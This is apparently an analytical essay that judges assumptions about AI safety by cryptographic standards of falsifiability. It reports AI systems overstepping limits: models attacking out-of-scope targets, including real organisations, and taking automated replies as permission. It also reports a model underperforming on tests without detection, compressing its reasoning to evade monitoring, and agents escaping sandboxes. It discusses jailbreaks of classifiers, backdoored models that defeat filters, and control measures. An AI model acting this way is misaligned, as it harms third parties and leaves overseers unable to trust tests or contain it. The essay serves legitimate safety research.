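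People who have the weights can also study the system's internal computation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to distinguish real user prompts from test prompts using models' internal activations. In every model, the classifiers could do this from at least one layer, whether or not the model's output mentioned the difference. Researchers can also alter these activations while a model runs, which is called steering, to make it behave as though it were in real use.

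Researchers can test methods for finding hidden behaviour on models whose hidden behaviour they already know. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in real use. They therefore knew what a successful method should find. Steering the model to act as if it were in real use reduced the number of type hints.

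These experiments are an advantage over tests on people, but they do not yet give testers a dependable referee. Steering affects models by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions, and a method that finds a planted habit may miss one that arose in ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem shows that having the weights does not always help. Many of the most capable systems are also closed, so outsiders can run them but not study their weights. METR says that the usual tests before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

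## Assumptions about what AI systems cannot do

Claims that an AI system cannot do something seem to be the easiest assumptions about AI to test, because one genuine demonstration refutes them. In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues proposed in *CAPTCHA* to base security on tasks that most people can do and current programs cannot. They traced the idea to an unpublished manuscript by Naor.

A CAPTCHA is a test that a program generates and grades, and that most people pass but current programs fail. Yahoo! showed its users a distorted word to stop programs from opening thousands of email accounts a minute. Nobody can prove that every program must fail such a test, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is a program that passes it. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore required a reduction, meaning that anyone who writes a program that passes the test can use it to solve a problem that experts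 consider hard.

### Hard AI problems

In their definition, an AI problem consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and the correct answers. Some fraction of people must answer a random instance correctly with probability above δ. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it takes time at most τ on every instance and answers a random one correctly with probability at least δ. The problem is a *(δ, τ)-hard AI problem* if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that one is hard to find.

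This is close to Naor's way of stating assumptions, except for its last clause. The word "current" limits the claim to programs people have already written. An undiscovered program that solves the problem would not make the claim false, so the definition avoids the difficulty Rogaway found with fixed hash functions.

The clause about agreement is harder to defend, because no referee can check it by computation. Von Ahn and colleagues argued that cryptographers also rely on consensus, for example when they assume that nobody can factor 1024-bit numbers with current algorithms and computers. They conceded that many AI researchers expected programs to solve every hard AI problem eventually.

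"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" argues that either outcome is useful, because either a CAPTCHA distinguishes people from programs or somebody has solved a useful AI problem. The paper considers this an advantage over factoring, since a fast factoring algorithm would be useful mainly for breaking codes.

AI problems have no key size to increase, but a designer can widen the gap between people and programs by repeating the test. If a person passes with probability 0.9 and a program with probability 0.1, requiring two passes out of three raises the person's chance to 97.2% and lowers the program's to 2.8%. Repetition works as long as people pass more often than programs. A CAPTCHA only has to resist the programs that exist when someone takes it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades.

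Google researchers reported in 2014 that a neural network could read the company's hardest distorted-text puzzles with over 99% accuracy. The assumption that AI systems could not read those puzzles therefore failed, but the research produced a better way for computers to read text.

### How long recent claims lasted

People often claim that AI systems lack some ability because the systems score low on a benchmark. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 very difficult mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before.

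The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early failures may have been correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% for leading models around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation calling this a "meaningful step change".

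When FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 appeared, no current system scored above 10% on either test. That claim stopped being true for FrontierMath within fourteen months, and probably well before that, since scores usually rise in stages. It stopped being true for ARC-AGI-3 in less than five months, by which time Claude Opus 5 had passed 30%. By comparison, the assumption behind SIKE lasted eleven years.

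A benchmark with a few dozen fixed problems is also a weaker test than a CAPTCHA in that someone who obtained the problems in advance could pass without any advance in AI. Von Ahn and colleagues required a CAPTCHA to remain hard for an attacker who knows everything about it except the random choices made for each attempt. They therefore did not count a test that takes its questions from a secret book as a CAPTCHA. Fresh random problems would remove this weakness from benchmarks, but nobody can automatically generate research-level mathematics problems together with their answers.

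### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

A system may have an ability that testers fail to bring out. The 62.7% for Astra came from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text. If the foundation had run only the standard harness, people could have concluded that more than a third of the test was beyond Astra's ability.

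Refusals can also look like inability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, but it declined to answer many questions. Counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 90%. Its real ability lies somewhere between the two figures, so the test doesn't show whether Astra falls above or below the expert baseline.

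In another test, Astra had to pick the one protein out of five that binds to a given target. It scored 0.0%, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out from the name of a variable in the test software how many correct answers to expect, and retired the test. A success refutes a claim of inability only if the system used the ability in question.

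OpenAI treats all such evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or other tools might bring out more. A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when researchers instructed it to.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

Some claims about what AI systems cannot do concern what people can do with their help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also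 use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 participants with access to the models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial is too small to show that the models were no help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models more than doubling a novice's chance of success.

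Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results slightly favoured the models. Participants with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis devised afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

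The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk.

A security assumption has to hold against the best attacker within its limits, but a trial like this measures the average volunteer. Its result also applies only to the models the volunteers used, and developers had released stronger ones by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, rather than assuming it cannot, because the model exceeded the company's thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI calls this a precaution that further laboratory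 trials might change.

### What a single pass can compute

One claim of inability does have mathematical support. Most language models are transformers, which represent a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). A fixed number of layers then update the vectors. Each layer updates all the vectors at the same time, using information from the others. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. The computation up to that point is called a single pass.

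Complexity theorists compare such parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

- The number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n.
- The depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, does not grow at all.
- The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, and each may have any number of inputs.

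A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. In the class *NC¹*, a gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n. NC¹ contains TC⁰, and theorists generally believe that it is larger, though nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is not even known whether TC⁰ equals P.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer computes only functions in TC⁰ in a single pass if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than log n, where n is the input length. Such proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. Averaging n numbers requires majority gates, but each layer still has a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers does too. David Chiang extended the result in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) to far higher precision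 than any practical system uses.

If the numbers have a constant number of bits, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute the majority of arbitrarily long inputs, so this limit does not depend on any unproved assumption.

One problem thought to lie outside TC⁰ is finding the final order of five cups in a row, labelled A to E, after a list of n instructions for rearranging them. For example, swapping the first two cups gives BACDE, moving the first cup to the end then gives ACDEB, and swapping the second and last gives ABDEC. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in a single pass for lists of every length.

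As with the discrete logarithm problem, random lists are as hard to solve as the worst ones. You can disguise a list by adding a new random rearrangement to the end of each instruction and cancelling it at the start of the next. Every instruction is then random, and only the last added rearrangement affects the final order, so anyone who knows that rearrangement can undo it. If fixed-depth circuits got 60% of random lists right, slightly deeper ones could solve any list by disguising it in many ways, solving each version, and taking the most common answer.

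Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is another likely example, given in *Let Me Think!* (2025), of what transformers cannot do without written steps. The paper presents it only as evidence because it also rests on unproved beliefs about complexity classes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu with the first unconditional limits for multi-layer text-generating transformers, which require no such beliefs. These limits depend on a model's width, defined as the product of its number of attention heads, the size of its vectors and the number of bits in each value. For any given input length, a wide enough model is therefore not bound by them.

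### How written steps remove the limit

A model can avoid the limit of a single pass by writing intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next pass. In the cup problem, it can write down the order after every instruction. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and one instruction, which a single pass can easily compute.

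The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many intermediate steps it writes. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers of logarithmic precision stay within TC⁰ if the number of written tokens grows only like log n. If that number may grow polynomially, one standard type of transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise concluded in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a linear number gives more power on sequential problems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports experiments in which written steps helped transformers with few layers on such problems.

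These results assume suitable weights, so they do not guarantee that training will find them. The limits on a single pass are more robust because they hold for every choice of weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect these limits to apply beyond transformers. Parallel computation makes it possible to train very large models, and any design that shares this parallelism will probably have similar limits.

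### Why the limit settles little at real sizes

The claim that no fixed-depth transformer solves the cup problem at every length is about as well founded as a cryptographic assumption. It is precise and concerns a problem that theorists studied before transformers existed, and many of them would like to know whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. But the claim is compatible with success at any particular length.

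Two neighbouring instructions can always be merged into one, and a parallel machine can merge all the pairs at once. Each round halves the list, so 18 rounds are enough for 262,144 instructions. Kolaitis and Sengupta give about the same number of tokens as an example of a real model's maximum input. A transformer could in principle carry out about one round per layer, so a few dozen layers might solve the problem for every list that fits in the input. The asymptotic result gives no estimate for the sizes in use, as with the quasi-polynomial attack on module lattices.

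A demonstration could not refute the claim either. If a transformer tracked the cups through a million instructions in a single pass, that would be consistent with the theorem, because the same transformer could still fail at a billion.

### Reasoning without written steps

Some safety researchers hope that a model has to write down any difficult reasoning where people or other programs can read it. A model planning complicated sabotage would then reveal the plan in its chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

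The circuit theorems support this hope only in part. To apply them, researchers would have to show that sabotage requires a long sequence of dependent steps, as the cup problem does, and that the sequence is too long for the model's layers. Even then, the theorems would imply only that the model must write something, and a reader might not be able to understand it.

Researchers can measure how much a model does in a single pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* recounts that in 2021, the success rate of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, fell by a factor of two to three for each extra operation in a chain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later measured time horizons like METR's, but for mathematics competition problems that models answer without any written reasoning. According to OpenAI's system card, the horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9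 minutes for Astra.

Before Astra, someone could have assumed that no model could solve half of all ten-minute competition problems without written steps. That assumption would have been falsifiable, and the measurements for Sol would have supported it. Astra appears to refute it by a factor of three. However, AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the figure, because the model may have seen some of the problems during training and remembered the answers instead of reasoning.

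AISI also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models. The reasoning was still generally understandable but contained more unclear phrases. AISI concluded that Astra has capabilities that could let it evade monitoring. It did not test whether Astra does so, and made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall.

OpenAI stated on 3 September 2026 that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. When researchers told the model to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide substantial reasoning inside unrelated text, and therefore suggested that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This claim is narrower than the original hope, and how much it covers depends on the model. If AISI's estimate is right, "little reasoning" now includes some problems that take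 a skilled person half an hour.

The circuit theorems could also stop applying if the architecture changes. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which send the vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token. If the number of loops is fixed, the model is deeper only by a constant factor, and each pass remains in TC⁰. If the number grows with the length of the input, they no longer apply. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

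## Assumptions about what AI systems will not do

Once an AI system is able to do something harmful, its developer can no longer rely on the system being unable to do it and has to assume that it will not. Such an assumption can be judged by the same standards as a hardness assumption: whether anyone has stated it exactly, whether someone could show it to be false, whether it amounts to more than "this method is safe", and how hard people have tried to refute it.

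### Staying within the task

One claim of this kind is that a model working on a security exercise will leave computers outside the exercise alone. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of this claim before OpenAI released Astra. The institute asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated everything Astra dealt with, so no real computer was at risk. The classifiers that normally block such activity were off so that the institute could measure what the model would attempt. The institute looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use.

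GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of simulated runs (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. An assumption that Astra would do this in fewer than 1% of such runs would therefore have been false.

Like the bank's claim about access codes, the test had a fixed system, a source of inputs and a rule for recognising failures. But the boundary of a task is harder to define than a 12-digit code. When the institute reran the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the original rate therefore depended on the wording of the instructions. Even so, if the runs were independent, a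 system with a true failure rate of 1% would fail four or more times in only about one in 700 sets of 49 runs.

The referee must also decide what counts as consent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A referee who counted the automated reply as permission would report a lower failure rate.

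The claim is weakest on independence. A developer who releases Astra because "Astra stays within its task" is in Alice's position, since the assumption is the safety claim itself. If the assumption fails, people learn that one model misbehaves, and they have to start again with the next one.

### Real targets and simulated ones

The institute's main reservation is that Astra may have detected the simulation and acted differently because of it. A model that attacks only when it believes nobody can be hurt would be less worrying, but an incident in July 2026 makes this explanation harder to rely on.

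The institute had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was standard in such tests at the time, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

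A developer might fall back on the weaker assumption that the model will not attack anyone it believes is real. Testing this requires a way to find out what the model believes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports two methods, tried on simulated copies of the July exercise, that gave conflicting results. In its reasoning during the exercise, Mythos 5 frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. If its direct answers show what it believes, the weaker assumption is false. If its reasoning does, the assumption may be true but gives little protection, because the model can convince itself that anyone is simulated.

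Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for a model that has already made the same mistake with real people, but it would be too strict for a model that could reliably tell simulations from real interactions.

The failure rate also depends on where a test begins. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed one of the July runs from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. A developer could state an honest assumption about either this rate or the nine runs in 43, though neither is the model's "true" rate.

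AISI knew what to test in September largely because of incidents such as the one in July. It says that information about past incidents is valuable, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an urgent open problem. On 9 September, OpenAI added a similar warning to Astra's system card, stating that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

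### A prize for defeating a filter

Companies also publish challenges, much as RSA Security did with its list of numbers. The best-known challenge is for Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in early 2025. These are separate programs that check a user's messages to a model and the model's replies, and block exchanges about topics such as chemical weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. The challenge invited people to refute the claim that nobody could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the defence on a whole range of forbidden questions.

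Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000. It counted 183 active participants and estimated that they spent over 3,000 hours trying. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

For a week in February 2025, anyone could attack an improved version, which had eight levels, each with a forbidden question. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000.

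After 3,000 hours without a break, the simple model of failed attacks from the section on lattices gives a 55% chance (3,700/6,700) of a break in the next 3,700 hours, which roughly fits the result. The calculation is only a rough guide because the two contests tested different versions, and the second version had to let more harmless requests through.

RSA Security could not repair a factored number, but Anthropic can change its classifiers after each successful attack. Each change improves the product but makes the record of failed attacks weaker evidence of its security, since nobody has yet attacked the new version. Checking an attack was also less reliable than checking a factorization by multiplication, because a person or program had to judge whether a reply was detailed enough to count.

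Other published defences have also failed against attackers who adapt to them. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past every system it tested, although Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours.

### Theorems about filters

Goldwasser, whose work on backdoors and on classifying assumptions appeared earlier, also co-wrote *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which asks whether a perfect filter is possible. The paper considers filters that can send prompts to a model while they are being trained, but cannot see the model's internals when in use.

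Their main theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve. In one version, the solver has to find the result of squaring a number many times modulo N. For example, squaring 2 a hundred times modulo 143 gives 42. Someone who knows that 143 = 11·13 can work out that the powers of 2 repeat every 60 steps. Since 2^100 leaves remainder 16 when divided by 60, she only has to compute 2^16, which takes four squarings. The assumption is that nobody can take such a shortcut without the factors, even with many computers working at once.

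Call a program that writes harmless prompts G, and suppose it can produce a large variety of them. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for every such G there are a model M′ and a second program G′, about as fast as G, such that:

- prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful outputs
- no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell the prompts of G′ from those of G.

The restriction to faster filters is reasonable for most uses. If the filter needed as much computing power as the model, the developer could use the filter's model instead, and would also have to explain why the filter should be trusted.

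Ball and colleagues can assume less when the model cooperates with the attacker, as a model with a planted backdoor might. If the model M′ and the attacker G′ share a secret key, the result requires only that one-way functions exist, and it covers every polynomial-time filter, including those slower than the model. If G′ uses only a public key, the result requires public-key encryption.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about filters that check a model's outputs. For every model M, there is a model M′ with a similar running time, and a standard of harm by which the outputs of M′ are harmful, such that no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from M's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But neither the filter nor the model has direct access to the standard of harm, and the theorem lets that standard be chosen to suit M′. The theorem therefore shows little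 about outputs whose harm anyone can recognise, which Ball and colleagues note are trivial to filter.

These are all worst-case results. They refute the claim that every model has an efficient filter, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct is contrived. The theorems don't show that an ordinary model has prompts of this kind, or that the classifiers in Anthropic's contest had to fail. The paper's conclusion that safety "cannot be achieved" by external filters goes further than the theorems, unless "achieved" means guaranteed for every possible model.

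Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They give the example of a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which people considered a theoretical edge case until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The Fiat–Shamir attack of 2025 likewise followed years of contrived counterexamples. These cases are a good reason not to promise that a filter is complete, but they don't show how often a particular filter fails.

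### The no-coincidence conjecture

Someone who can see the weights may be able to do better than a filter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate how often a model will fail by studying its internal computation instead of waiting for a failure. This programme is based on the idea that when a computation has a very unlikely property, there is always a reason that people could check. The section on falsifiable assumptions about AI gave Christiano's version of this idea for neural networks. In 2025 ARC published an exact version for reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits using only steps that can be undone.

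Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings. Call C *surprising* if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. As with Christiano's networks, we would expect about 2^n such inputs if C behaved randomly, so having none needs an explanation.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V with two properties:

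1. For every surprising circuit C, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V accepts C and π.
2. For at least 99% of random circuits C, V rejects C and π for every string π.

The advice is meant to explain why the circuit has no examples. Both properties are needed, because a verifier could satisfy the first by accepting every circuit or the second by rejecting every circuit. V may accept some circuits that are not surprising, as long as they are rare among random circuits.

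The conjecture is precise and does not depend on any particular safety method. But it claims only that some verifier exists, so defeating one proposed V does not refute it. The extractor in a knowledge assumption creates the same obstacle. Even for one proposed V, only the second property is easy to attack, by drawing random circuits and finding advice that V wrongly accepts too often. To attack the first, a critic has to show that a circuit is surprising and that V accepts no advice for it, and in general both involve ruling out exponentially many strings.

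Refuting the conjecture without further assumptions would also prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, which means that every true statement of the form "this puzzle has no solution" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. V could then require a proof that C has no examples, and the conjecture would be true.

A critic can still look for a conditional refutation, like the one Bellare and Palacio found for KEA2. The natural way is to build surprising circuits and scramble them until they look random. But if she can prove that her method always yields surprising circuits, that proof and a record of her random choices explain why C is surprising, and the verifier V can check that those choices produce C. A counterexample would therefore have to be a circuit that is surprising for a reason nobody can write down briefly, and such a circuit is hard to exhibit.

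Aaronson suspects that this is the normal case. He and Dunbar needed a condition on random neural networks because in some of them the signals converge as they pass through the layers, so the output is nearly the same for every input and there is nothing to explain. They showed that, in networks exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs for different inputs become uncorrelated exactly when the function applied at each unit averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this condition but meets it once its average is subtracted.

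Even if the conjecture were proved, the advice might exist without anyone being able to find it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC explains that someone could in principle obfuscate a network so well that its weights reveal nothing beyond its behaviour. ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. He also admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice, and says that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag".

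### Estimates that can be tested now

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a related conjecture that is easier to test. ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, some method of reading the weights can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs, given the same resources. The method only has to do this well on average over networks with random weights.

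These methods must never assume that unseen inputs resemble those already seen. ARC gives the example of whether numbers below 2^30 more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose that someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. A pollster would estimate a 4% excess of even cases among all the numbers. ARC's method starts by guessing that the two cases balance and that different numbers behave independently, so it adjusts only for the 1,000 numbers checked and estimates an excess of 40 out of 2^30, which is practically zero. If the guess of independence is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too, and ARC hopes that someone can then supply an argument that corrects it.

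Anyone can test a proposed estimator by giving it and a sampling program the same computing time on many random networks and comparing their errors. According to ARC's researcher, one estimator beats sampling for a simple type of network with normally distributed inputs. But the general principle is that "there is a method" for each type of network, so the failure of one estimator does not refute the principle.

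The largest gap is between random networks and trained ones. Developers want to know about trained networks, which have been adjusted to produce outputs that look good to users and perhaps fool them. Nobody has shown that the same methods can estimate how often a large trained model would cause a disaster.

### What debate has to assume

Other researchers would prefer to train systems in a way that rewards honesty. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about a question before a human judge and training rewards the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to attack, so that even a judge who knew much less than the debaters would reach the right answer.

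Complexity theorists have proved that a weak verifier can check the claims of a far more powerful prover by asking it the right questions. Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022 hoping to apply such theorems. But he notes that the theorems all require a mathematical statement to verify, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice" as one.

Mathematical statements also pose a problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number N is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to √N into a million ranges and claims, separately for each range, that no number in it divides N. Its opponent can tell with a quick test that N is not prime, so exactly one of these claims is false. But to say which one, the opponent would have to find roughly where the factor lies, and this may be too hard. If it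 is, the judge sees a careful argument in which nobody can point to a mistake.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover–estimator debate* to deal with such arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover can then dispute an estimate. In the example, the estimator no longer has to find the false claim, because it can honestly give each claim a probability of 0.999999. The dishonest prover cannot show that any estimate is wrong unless it finds the factor.

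But a dishonest estimator can use the same answer against an honest prover. If N is prime, every claim is certain, but the estimator can again say 0.999999 each time. The prover can expose an error of at most one in a million in the estimate for any single claim. If the claims were independent, a million such errors would reduce the estimated probability that all the claims hold from 1 to about 0.37.

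The guarantee therefore requires *stability*, meaning that the honest prover's claim has an argument whose conclusion barely changes when all the estimates change slightly. Under this condition, the prover can win with about as much computation as its opponent. An argument that needs a large majority of a million claims to be true can meet the condition, but one that needs all of them to be true fails it.

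Researchers can already test whether a given argument is stable by changing the estimates and recomputing the conclusion. But a developer would need to assume that every important question has a stable argument that the prover can find. Finding one unstable argument does not refute this assumption, because a stable one may exist. The condition does have the merit of independence, since it concerns arguments, and people with no interest in debate could study it.

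### A safety case as a list of assumptions

A safety case, as UK AISI uses the term, is an organised argument for why it is safe to train or use an AI system in a particular setting. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, the institute's chief scientist, sketched one that relies on debate. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The argument depends on the four claims in the table. The second column gives a judgement of what people could test with today's systems.

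| Claim in the sketch | What could be tested now |
|---|---|
| Training has made the system good at debate | Whether any available opponent beats it, but not whether it is holding back a better strategy |
| Good play in debate means that the system is mostly honest | Whether this holds on questions with known answers, but not on those too hard for people to check |
| The system will not become much less honest in use | Its honesty on samples of real work, if a referee can later establish the truth |
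| The setting can tolerate some errors | How much damage a deliberately dishonest system could do in an exercise |

The fourth claim is the easiest to state exactly, because a company can decide how much damage it will accept and hire people to try to cause more. The argument depends most on the second claim, which is also the hardest to check. Researchers can measure it only on questions that people can answer without debate, but debate is meant for supervising systems on the questions that people can't answer otherwise. The first claim also needs "exploration guarantees" (the sketch's term), because training cannot reward or punish a strategy that the system never tries.

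In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases before training runs. Nobody can test the system's behavior at that point because it does not exist yet, so the case has to assume something about the training method or about how similar the new model will be to earlier ones. The simplest assumption is that the new model will behave no worse than the last. This is falsifiable, but AISI's figures suggest it would have failed twice in a row for attacks outside a task. The rate of these attacks rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 6.3% for Sol and 29.2% for Astra.

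A safety case could instead assume that the system will lack dangerous abilities, and in November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing this about cyberattacks. OpenAI can no longer make that argument for Astra, which it places at its Critical level of cyber capability. A developer planning a stronger model would also have trouble making it.

The remaining assumption is that other safeguards will hold. Suppose that a new model attempts an attack in 8% of runs, that the sandbox (the closed environment in which it works) fails to contain 1% of attempts, and that a monitor misses 10% of those. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected escape in 12,500 runs. But this calculation treats the three failures as unrelated, and a model capable of a sophisticated attack is probably also better at finding holes in the sandbox and hiding from the monitor. AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring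 could both become less reliable as models improve. If half of all attempts escaped the sandbox and the monitor missed half of those, there would be one undetected escape in 50 runs.

Even so, claims about sandboxes are in one respect better assumptions than claims about conduct. "No program in this environment can reach an outside address" is exact, can be refuted by one successful connection, and does not depend on the model's goals. A developer can offer a prize for breaking it before any training starts. Such claims have also failed in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet.
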